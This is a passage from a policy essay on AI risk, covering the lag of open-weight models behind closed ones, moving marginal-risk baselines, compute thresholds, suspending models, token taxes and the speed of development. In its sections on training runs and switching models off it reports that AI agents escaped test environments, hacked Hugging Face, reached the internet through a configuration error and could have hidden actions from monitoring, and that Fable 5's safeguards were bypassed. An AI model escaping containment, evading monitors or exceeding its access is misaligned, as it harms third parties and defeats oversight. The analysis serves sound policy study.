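By October 2026 Z.ai's next version, GLM-5.3, had become the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. People will probably use GLM-5.2 less as a result, but it remains available. This permanence is also part of the appeal of open weights, because a hospital or software company that builds on an open-weight model knows the provider can't alter it or switch it off.

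### How soon a capability reaches the stock

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that, since January, the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Scores for single models are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the 8-point gap.

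UK AISI measured only cyber skills. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. The institute also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than a weaker closed model released seven months before it. UK AISI considered the network tests weaker evidence because it has few of them.

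Other estimates are similar, although they cover different skills. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the general gap at four to eight months in December 2025, using outside data. The blogger yaroslavvb compared models on another combined index in June 2026 in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several more estimates.

| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
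|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| UK AISI, December 2025 | General capability | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General capability, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured for most of 2025, but the later Epoch AI figure, from a different test, does not show further narrowing. Public tests may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a gap almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, though this may be partly because testers often run open models through outside providers whose versions perform worse.

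These lags measure how long ago closed models first reached open models' current level, but open models may need longer than that to catch up with today's closed models. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on yaroslavvb's index and matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model at the time scored 60. Epoch AI compared its 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

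In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had seen. A lag of four to seven months would bring those skills to open models between August and November, but the institute warned that its results don't predict this. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a later joint test by the institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found that Kimi K3, then the best open-weight model for cyberattacks, was still far behind the leading American models.

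If a government controls only closed models, its controls delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by roughly the lag between closed and open models. UK AISI regards this lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the strongest closed models can repair their systems before similar capabilities circulate without safeguards.

### Copies last, but their harm can fall

The availability of a released model decays at a rate close to zero, since files don't wear out and one surviving copy is enough to make more. The harm it can do may still fall, for example when companies repair the software flaws it could have exploited.

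Suppose a released model adds a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each month. If that hazard stays constant, the chance of catastrophe over ten years is about 11 percent. If better defences reduce the hazard by 5 percent each month, the ten-year chance is about 2 percent. This improvement enters the persistence factor as a negative growth rate of the damage slope, which has much the same effect as decay of the stock.

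How fast harm falls depends on the kind of harm. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a post on the EA Forum, considers models that could help people make biological weapons. Companies that make DNA to order could screen orders much better, and far more advanced biodefence might eventually remove the danger. Until those defences exist, the risk would rise as researchers design more dangerous viruses and knowledge of them spreads, so the post predicts that releasing such models now would cause many deaths.

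Defence is quicker in software, but a fix can also help attackers. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about \$1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. Patching therefore reduces harm from a model only as quickly as users receive the patches, and faster attackers leave developers less time to deliver them.

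A government can't shrink the stock of released weights, so it can influence the effects of already published models only through defences and the people who use those models.

### What open release gives in return

Released weights let outsiders inspect a model and modify it for research. UK AISI's Model Transparency team relies on access to weights for some of its safety work. Users can run a model without sending their data to its maker, adapt it to a narrow task and pay only for the computing. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that open models also spread decisions about AI among more people and reduce market concentration. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven kinds of misuse, from biological weapons to voice cloning, and found that existing studies rarely measured the risk that open models add rigorously. They wanted policymakers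 to ask for such evidence instead of assuming that closed models are safer.

Defenders can use the same models as attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, quoted in the same article, called this overstated, since a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

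AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that a model's own safeguards are only one line of defence. Cybersecurity companies can repair flaws, social media platforms can moderate content and fertilizer sellers can control the ingredients of weapons, no matter who made the model. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, adds that users need computing power and tools as well as the weights to reproduce a model's performance (4o4 AI's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*).

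Computing power is a weaker obstacle than it may seem, at least for cyberattacks. At list prices, a long attempt to attack UK AISI's simulated network cost about \$85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, \$46 with GLM-5.2 and \$1.19 with V4-Pro. Running thousands of attempts at once would still take many chips, so Lambert's point holds better for large-scale attacks.

There is also direct evidence that the added risk of one release can be small. Before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that even this version didn't outperform o3, OpenAI's closed model, and didn't substantially advance what open models could already do. This is a stronger test than trying the model as released, since outsiders would make the same changes. However,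 OpenAI can ban users of o3 or withdraw it, so an equally capable open model can pose more risk.

### Judging a release by what is already available

OpenAI's experiment used a marginal-risk test, which measures how much a model adds to the risk that would exist without it. The test is reasonable for a single decision, because if anyone can already download an equally capable model, keeping a second one private gives up its benefits and prevents little harm.

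But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so limiting the risk that each release adds does not limit the total. Suppose a release is acceptable if it raises risk by no more than 5 percent above what is already available. Ten successive releases that each raise risk by 2 percent would all pass, but together they would raise it by 22 percent ($1.02^{10} \approx 1.22$). Measured against the original baseline, the third release would have failed, because $1.02^3$ is about 1.06. A developer can also get a much riskier model past this test by releasing a series of intermediate models first.

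The total doesn't grow if defences reduce it by about 2 percent between releases. A company could therefore account for accumulation by comparing the pace of releases with the pace of defence, but not by comparing its model with the latest rival model.

A marginal-risk test with a tolerance permits any addition below the limit without charge. The same reasoning would look odd for carbon dioxide, where a tax applies to every ton even though each adds almost nothing to the total.

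Several groups have criticised the moving baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, warned in 2025 of "risk creep", in which small increases in risk from many models compound. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as 2023 technology, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Against the second baseline, every model can look nearly safe while their combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises the same concern and adds that developers use different baselines.

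*Marginal risk is BS*, another LessWrong post, adds up the risk across companies instead of releases. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1 percent in a month, it rises by 10 percent. According to a footnote in the post, this can overestimate the danger. A second dangerous system may add little risk if the first is already enough to cause a catastrophe, and developers using similar technology will tend to succeed or fail together.

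A reader's reply to the post describes an extreme case in which three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and the first such system has only a 10 percent chance of being safe. The chance of catastrophe is 89.3 percent with three developers and 86.4 percent with two. The reader offered this as a correction to the post, since the third developer adds far less than a third of the risk. But each of the three adds less than 3 percentage points given the other two, so a test with a tolerance of 3 points would let all of them proceed.

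### Safety frameworks that follow a rival

By October 2025, thirteen AI organisations had published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and how they will respond. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six considered a model's risk relative to what competitors had made available.

| Company | What its framework provided in October 2025 |
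|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer built or released a highly capable model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It might relax security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | A model was critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
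| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | It considered what a model added to public research and tools, which might include other models |

Only the first three entries describe loosening protections in response to competitors. In the others, the baseline moves, because a new open release makes the next model look less novel. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic also used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, so one framework could contain both fixed and moving baselines.

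When OpenAI announced its clause in April 2025, it promised to confirm that the risk had changed before making any adjustment, to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. OpenAI began rewriting the whole framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), and the rewrite may change the clause.

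Williams and colleagues doubted that a company could make the comparison well. It would need to know how capable a rival's model is and how good that model's safeguards are, and companies struggle to establish either for their own models. Matching a rival leaves misuse unchanged only if criminals know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Accidents such as harmful health advice are different because they increase with the number of people using poorly protected models.

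Open weights make a rise in the baseline especially hard to reverse. When a rival's closed model sets the baseline, the baseline can fall again if the rival withdraws the model or improves its safeguards. An open release stays in the baseline permanently, so one careless developer can weaken the standard for everyone. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that one developer released a model after its own risk assessment, and that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

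The Frontier Model Forum pointed out that a permanently fixed baseline handicaps careful developers if others ignore it, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. A company held to a 2023 baseline might withhold a model even though anybody can already download one with the same capabilities, with no gain in safety. A fixed baseline is therefore more useful as a limit on the total that applies to every developer than as a rule one company imposes on itself.

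### Testing before publishing

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) sets out a policy for AI models whose harm is not known in advance. The regulator either approves a model for release or requires a test with a limited number of users. After the test, it allows full release or withdraws the model. In the paper's formal model, the chance of learning something from the test rises with the number of testers until it reaches 100%.

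They preferred this policy to a tax because developers tend to be more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm their models do, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic they are. This reason is unrelated to Weitzman's slopes. Charging developers for the actual damage afterwards doesn't correct their choices, because optimistic developers expect to owe little. Charging them in advance for the expected damage can correct the decision to release, but may lead to too much testing.

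The result depends on an explicit assumption that the regulator or developer can reverse a release, and that a withdrawn model does no further harm. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods. Its harm per period is 4 with a probability of 80 percent and 40 with a probability of 20 percent. The expected harm is therefore 11.2 per period, so a release without further information loses 1.2 per period. Suppose also that one period of use, even by a tenth of the users, reveals the true harm.

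| Policy | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release to everyone, withdraw if harmful | −1.2 | +4.8 | +3.6 |
| Publish the weights at once | −1.2 | −1.2 | −2.4 |
| Test a hosted version with a tenth of users, then publish or abandon | −0.12 | +4.8 | +4.7 |

The expected second-period gain is 4.8, from an 80 percent chance of a net benefit of 6. Trying the model on everyone is better than doing nothing if the release is reversible, but worse if the developer publishes the weights, because everybody then learns the true harm and nobody can act on it. The two-stage policy still works if the developer first tests a version on its own computers and publishes only afterwards.

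Even then, publishing weights should require a stricter standard than serving a closed model. The harm continues after the second period, and a small group of testers may not include the one person in a million who would misuse the model. People will modify the model after release, so the test should cover deliberately modified versions, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes conditions under which developers could share more capable models, with restricted access or none when there are credible threats of misuse. Restricted access lets developers withdraw a model only while its weights stay private.

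US oversight has so far focused on models that developers can still withdraw. A new voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but, according to The Next Web, doesn't yet cover open ones.

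## Training runs and models in service: risk tied to activity

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can stop training or serving the model, so part of the danger may be a flow that ends when the activity ends. Lawmakers have mostly chosen to measure training, although governments and companies have also had to switch off models in service.

### How the law counts a training run

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models that pose what it calls systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP to train it. The count is cumulative, so it includes the main pre-training run, compute used to generate synthetic training data, and fine-tuning before release. Developers of models above the threshold have to test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the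 models from theft. They can argue that a model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and may consider how many people use it, among other factors.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, including compute used in later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than \$500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

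None of these thresholds is a cap, since a developer may cross them as often as it likes. The duties also do not grow with the amount of compute. Suppose a developer uses $8\times10^{24}$ FLOP for pre-training and $3\times10^{24}$ for fine-tuning. The total is $1.1\times10^{25}$, so the European duties apply, and they would be the same if the total were ten times higher. If the developer instead trains two separate models with $8\times10^{24}$ FLOP each, it uses more compute, but the presumption covers neither model.

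Such rules therefore work like a fixed charge on each model above a set size. They treat the model as the unit of danger and compute as a stand-in for what the model can do. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, describe both the European threshold and the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in this way. Algorithmic progress makes compute an imperfect stand-in, which is why the Commission can change the threshold.

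### Danger during a run and danger from its result

A training run can do harm before anyone outside the company uses the model. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them still unreleased, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face.

Harm tied to AI activity is a flow, because it can only happen while AI agents are running. It depends on how many capable agents are at work, for how long, and what they can reach. A FLOP count measures this poorly, because a model has few ways to affect the outside world during pre-training, while in reinforcement learning, where it attempts tasks and learns from its scores, developers often let it run code or search for information. A short reinforcement learning run can therefore be more dangerous while it lasts than a long pre-training run.

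The finished model stays on the developer's computers after the training run ends. Its weights don't decay, so in that respect it is a stock. But as long as only the developer has them, it can delete them or decide never to use them. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved in a later incident, in September. A developer that publishes the weights loses this choice.

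California's law defines catastrophic risk to include risk from developing, storing, using or deploying a model. It also requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from their internal use of their own models. Whether these duties apply still depends on the compute used to train the model.

### The first run and the tenth

A tax on training would normally charge every FLOP at the same rate. A uniform rate is reasonable for carbon dioxide because a thousand drivers do about a thousand times as much harm as one. Ten similar training runs may not do ten times as much harm as one, because the first model at a new level of capability exposes the world to something it has not faced before, while later models of the same strength may change little.

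Suppose ten companies each use $10^{26}$ FLOP to train a similar model, and a government taxes compute at \$1 per $10^{18}$ FLOP. Each company pays \$100 million, and the government collects \$1 billion. Suppose also that the expected harm from all ten runs is \$1 billion, so the tax is right on average. The table shows three ways the harm could be divided.

| Where the danger comes from | Harm from the first run | Harm from each later run | Tax on each run |
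|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly from reaching a new level | \$910 million | \$10 million | \$100 million |
| Equally from every company that has a model | \$100 million | \$100 million | \$100 million |
| Mostly from careless latecomers | \$55 million | \$105 million | \$100 million |

In the first case the tax is wrong for every run. If the first run is worth \$500 million to its developer, the developer will pay the tax and go ahead, even though the run does more harm than good. If a later run is worth \$60 million, the developer will cancel it, even though it would do only \$10 million of harm.

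The first row is mostly step hazard. In the formula from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, step hazard depends on how fast the most capable system improves, so a company that only catches up adds none. So the objection is right about dangers that come from discovery, such as finding out that a more capable model behaves in ways nobody expected.

It fails when each additional operator is another chance for something to go wrong. Suppose each company with such a model has an independent 0.5 percent chance per year of losing control of it. With ten companies, the chance that at least one loses control is 4.9 percent a year, and the tenth company adds 0.48 percentage points, almost as much as the first. If the nine latecomers are less careful and each has a 1 percent chance, the combined risk is 9.1 percent, nearly all of it from them. The latecomers would add much less if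 the companies' risks were closely related.

Risk also grows with the number of copies running, because each one gives criminals another chance to misuse the model or makes an accident more likely. A latecomer that sells access cheaply may run far more copies than the leader. A latecomer that publishes its weights can add more danger than a leader that keeps its weights private. A FLOP tax on training doesn't account for these differences, and neither do the legal thresholds.

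A government could tie the tax to how close a run is to the frontier, for example by taxing only the compute above a quarter of the largest run so far. If that run used $10^{26}$ FLOP, a new run of $2\times10^{26}$ FLOP pays tax on $1.75\times10^{26}$, which is \$175 million. The tax-free amount then rises to $5\times10^{25}$ FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency triples over the next year, a follower can train an equally capable model with about $6.7\times10^{25}$ FLOP and pays about \$17 million. The leader pays about ten times as much as the follower, compared with three times as much under the flat tax.

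This moves the charge towards the first row of the table and away from the other two. It also gives each developer a reason to wait until a rival has moved the frontier. Developers also train at the same time, and nobody knows which model is the most capable until all of them are tested. Because only a handful of companies are near the frontier, a regulator could instead examine each planned run and permit or refuse it, which would be impractical for millions of drivers. This would let the regulator consider the operator as well as the amount of compute.

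### Switching a model off

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most powerful publicly available model, and gave a few trusted organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either. The order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

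The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. If so, attackers lost very little capability through the suspension. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter.

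The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day. Fortune reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision. While the controls were in place, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests than before.

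OpenAI instead paused some activity inside the company. After the July incident, it paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold for longer while smaller runs continued, according to Fortune. OpenAI says it also paused the use of its frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code. In September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, OpenAI stopped "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models.

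The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that reinforcement learning and "internal inference" resumed on 1 October. The wording suggests that the pause covered OpenAI's own use of the models but not its service to customers. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, and OpenAI says it fixed these.

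The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI evaluators METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review earlier in 2026, also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, according to Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). It also decided against releasing its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026)).

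Switching a model off avoids only the risk it would have posed while off. If a hosted model has a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a month, a 19-day suspension avoids about 0.06 percentage points of risk, and the hazard rate returns to its old level at the restart if nothing else has changed. Switching off reduces risk much more when the developer discovers that a model is more dangerous than it seemed. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a model carries a hazard of 5 percent a month. If nobody can withdraw the model, this possibility adds about 0.9 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe over a year. If the developer notices the hazard and withdraws the model within a month, the increase is about 0.1 percentage points. This benefit disappears if the first warning is the catastrophe itself.

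It also depends on whether someone can and will use the switch. OpenAI acted voluntarily in September. Anthropic acted because of an export control order, which distinguishes between users by nationality, not by what they do. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. The AI Kill Switch Act, which members of Congress introduced in July, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Throttling would in effect cap the flow, since the model would stay available but do less.

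### What the switch leaves behind

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. They lost access to it within days of its release, when few could have come to rely on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Switching off a model that hospitals, banks and government offices had used for five years would be much harder.

Dependence on an AI model is a stock, even though using the model is a flow. It builds up as organisations redesign their work around AI, let staff go and stop teaching the skills they no longer need. It lasts after the model stops, because people take time to relearn those skills. It also makes suspending the model more expensive. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of damage, and a suspension that would certainly prevent it costs 1 unit. A regulator should then suspend the model if the chance of catastrophe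 exceeds 1 percent. If dependence raises the cost of a suspension to 20 units, that threshold rises to 20 percent.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives a broader account of this kind of build-up. She uses "decisive" for the familiar risk of a sudden catastrophe, such as one caused by an uncontrollable superintelligence. In "accumulative" risk, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure computer systems and economic disruption, gradually weaken institutions until a shock that society could once have survived causes a collapse.

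In the stock equation, each year's use of AI adds some damage to institutions, and recovery removes a share of it. Suppose use adds 1 unit of damage a year and institutions can no longer withstand a serious shock once damage reaches 20. If they repair 10 percent of the damage each year, it levels off at 10 units, below the threshold. If they repair only 2 percent, the same yearly harm pushes damage towards 50 units, and it passes 20 after about 25 years. In the second case, turning off AI systems in year 30 would stop the additions, but damage would take years to fall below the threshold again.

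Nobody has measured these rates for institutions, and this is the weakest part of the accumulative argument. History suggests that recovery can be slow. Irwin and colleagues note that real wages in Britain stagnated from about 1790 to 1830, even as output per worker rose rapidly, because machines had weakened workers' bargaining power. Displaced workers eventually found jobs in factories. This supports a low decay rate for economic damage, but the damage was not permanent.

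*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that the damage could become permanent. People influence governments, companies and culture partly by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because these institutions need human workers, taxpayers and creators. If AI can do the work more cheaply, institutions will need people less and may respond to them less. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, as long as each company or government department makes the choice that suits it at the time. Those that refuse to replace people may lose out to competitors. The process reinforces itself, because whoever gains economic power can use it to influence laws and public opinion.

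Irwin and colleagues support the argument with the example of states that live on oil instead of taxing their citizens' work, and so have less reason to look after them. They claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia, a wealthy country that spends heavily on its citizens, though they have little say in how it is governed. Norway also has large oil revenues, and its government answers to voters. These examples suggest that a state can stop depending on its people's labour and still serve them, especially if its democratic institutions were strong before the oil money arrived.

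Another objection is that people could keep control without working if they owned the AI systems and those systems faithfully represented them. A good AI adviser might warn its owners that a convenient decision would reduce their influence later. This answers part of the argument, but only if ownership is widespread and the systems are trustworthy. Even then, owners would be under pressure to hand over more decisions when their competitors do. It is unclear whether disempowerment is likely, but it could happen without any accident or misuse, so a safety test on a single model would not detect it.

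### A charge on tokens

Advocates of a token tax, a charge on the use of AI, offer it as a remedy for such slow social harms. Irwin and colleagues define it as a surcharge on sales of a model's output. At a rate of 10 percent, the AI company would pay the government 10 cents on a \$1 bill for tokens. The tax would apply only to AI companies above a revenue threshold, and only to sales to final consumers, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt.

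Irwin and colleagues see two main advantages in the tax. Governments could collect it where the customer is, so countries without AI companies or data centres would also receive revenue. Governments could also enforce it through the cloud companies that run the models, which already record how much compute their customers use.

Enforcement would have three stages, each a fallback for the one before:

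1. The cloud company checks the token count from outside, without seeing how the model works.
2. If this fails, the government charges a standard amount for that type of model, as Norway does when it sets its own reference prices for taxing oil.
3. If this fails too, the AI company has to open its model to auditors.

Only the third stage would work now, because the first two are unsolved research problems. The number of tokens in a text depends on its language and on the software that divides it up, so a company can choose software that produces a low count. Reasoning models also generate tokens that the customer never sees. A company could charge customers for many tokens and declare few to the tax office.

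Irwin and colleagues prefer tokens to FLOP because a token tax tracks the work that AI does. If a developer halves the compute needed to write a website's code, a tax on FLOP would raise half as much from that job, while the number of tokens stays the same. But the tax they propose is a percentage of the bill. If competition leads developers to pass the saving on to customers, the price halves and so does the tax. If prices fall fivefold a year, the low end of the range in *The Price of Progress*, the tax on a job that cost \$1 would fall from 10 cents to 0.4 cents in two years. Only a fixed sum per token would keep the tax on the job constant.

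The token tax has larger gaps as a charge on the dangers in this section. OpenAI's July and September incidents happened in its own testing and training, where it sold no tokens, so the tax on them would have been zero. The exemption for businesses, which follows Korinek and Lockwood's advice, would also cover a company that replaces its call-centre staff with AI, and much of the dependence builds up this way. Irwin and colleagues present token taxes as a kind of robot tax, which is meant to remove companies' incentive to choose machines over workers, yet the exemption leaves that incentive in place.

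Timing matters because the harm accumulates. Irwin and colleagues argue that governments should pass the tax before they lose their reason to care about citizens. They also suggest applying it only once AI produces transformative growth or profits, so that falling prices can spread the technology first. A law could pass early and take effect later, but the tax would then do nothing to slow dependence during the years when it grows fastest. The tax might also give governments a stake in growing dependence, since a treasury that relies on token revenue gains when people use more tokens.

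The tax would miss companies that run open-weight models on their own chips, because they buy no tokens and no cloud provider sees what they do. Irwin and colleagues propose an international register of advanced chips and technology that would let inspectors verify how owners use them. The tax would also need support from the countries where the large AI companies are based. When European governments taxed digital services, many of which American companies provide, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a coalition of countries as large as the European Union would be harder to pressure.

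## Slowing or pausing development: which risks shrink and which grow

The pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks, and each covered only one company's models. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, has listed ways to hold back leading developers for much longer, including a temporary halt to all work on stronger models. Whether such a halt would make a catastrophe less likely depends partly on how much of the danger is state hazard, which builds up every month, and how much is step hazard, which comes with each advance. Slower development adds months of state hazard and reduces step hazard only if speed itself makes advances more dangerous.

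### Why faster progress can lower total risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that slowing technological development can increase the risk of catastrophe if risky technology already exists. They conclude that the growth rate that minimises this risk is typically positive and may easily be high. They analyse technology as a whole, including AI, and define catastrophe as human extinction or an equally permanent loss of welfare.

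An earlier draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), starts with a model in which danger depends only on the level of technology. Let $h(A)$ be the yearly hazard at technology level $A$, and $\dot A$ the speed at which technology advances. The cumulative hazard over all future years is

$$\int_0^\infty h(A_t)\,dt = \int_{A_0}^\infty \frac{h(A)}{\dot A}\,dA.$$

The left side of the equation is the total danger summed over years, and the right side is the same total summed over levels. Doubling the speed of development halves the time spent at each level, which halves the danger there.

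Suppose the world has to pass through three stages with yearly hazards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 percent, after which it is safe. If each stage takes 20 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.14 and the chance of catastrophe is about 13 percent. If each stage takes 10 years, the chance is about 7 percent. But between years 10 and 20, people in the faster world face five times the hazard of people in the slower one, so speeding up looks like a mistake during that decade.

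If technology stops for good, the yearly risk of catastrophe never goes away. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe is 63 percent after 1,000 years and more than 99 percent after 5,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in disaster.

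If later technology never becomes safe enough, a catastrophe is certain at any speed of development. So in this model, faster progress either lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens or leaves it unchanged.

### How wealth pays for safety

This argument doesn't explain why later technology should be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who divides what the economy can produce between consumption and safety. They assume that new technology always raises the hazard unless the planner spends more on safety.

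While people are poor, they value extra consumption highly and the planner spends little or nothing on safety, so the hazard rises. As they grow richer, they value extra consumption less and their lives more, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the pattern in which pollution rises and then falls as countries develop. Faster growth brings the safer period forward, and the prospect of a richer future gives the planner a reason to spend more on safety now.

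The result holds only if spending can lower the hazard without reducing consumption below its previous level, and if the value of an extra dollar falls by more than half when consumption doubles. If that value falls by half or less, the hazard does not shrink fast enough, and a catastrophe eventually happens even under the best policy.

In their illustration, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today, peaks in about 25 years and then declines, and the chance of surviving for good is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology skips a cumulative hazard of about 0.011 and raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the inputs to make the curve easy to see, so the example shows how the mechanism works but doesn't estimate the size of its effect.

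### When speed itself adds danger

Some dangers come from the act of making a discovery rather than from living with it afterward. In a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let this hazard depend on the speed of development raised to a power $\zeta$. With $\zeta = 1$, the total risk is the same at any speed. With $\zeta$ above 1, running ten experiments at once is more dangerous than running the same ten in sequence. The exponent could exceed 1 if developers need time between advances to notice problems.

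In the example from the basic ideas above, a system had a state hazard of 0.01 a month, and the advance to its successor had a step hazard of 0.06. Suppose that step hazard applies to an advance that takes six months. The table shows the total hazard for faster and slower advances.

| Length of the advance | State hazard | Total if step hazard is proportional to speed ($\zeta = 1$) | Total if step hazard rises with the square of speed ($\zeta = 2$) |
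|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 6 months | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 12 months | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

If the step hazard is proportional to the speed of the advance, the fastest advance is the safest. With $\zeta = 2$, the safest advance takes six months, and taking three months is as risky as taking twelve. If the state hazard were 0.04 a month instead of 0.01, the safest length would fall to three months, because each month of waiting would add more risk.

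A passage from the December 2025 version, quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), makes the same point in general terms. If hazard rises more than in proportion to speed, the safest growth rate may be finite, but it remains positive as long as there is any state risk. Stopping forever is therefore not the safest choice, but slowing down could still reduce long-term risk if the present speed is above the safest one. 2PM goes too far in concluding that slowing down doesn't reduce long-term risk.

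### Objections to the case for speed

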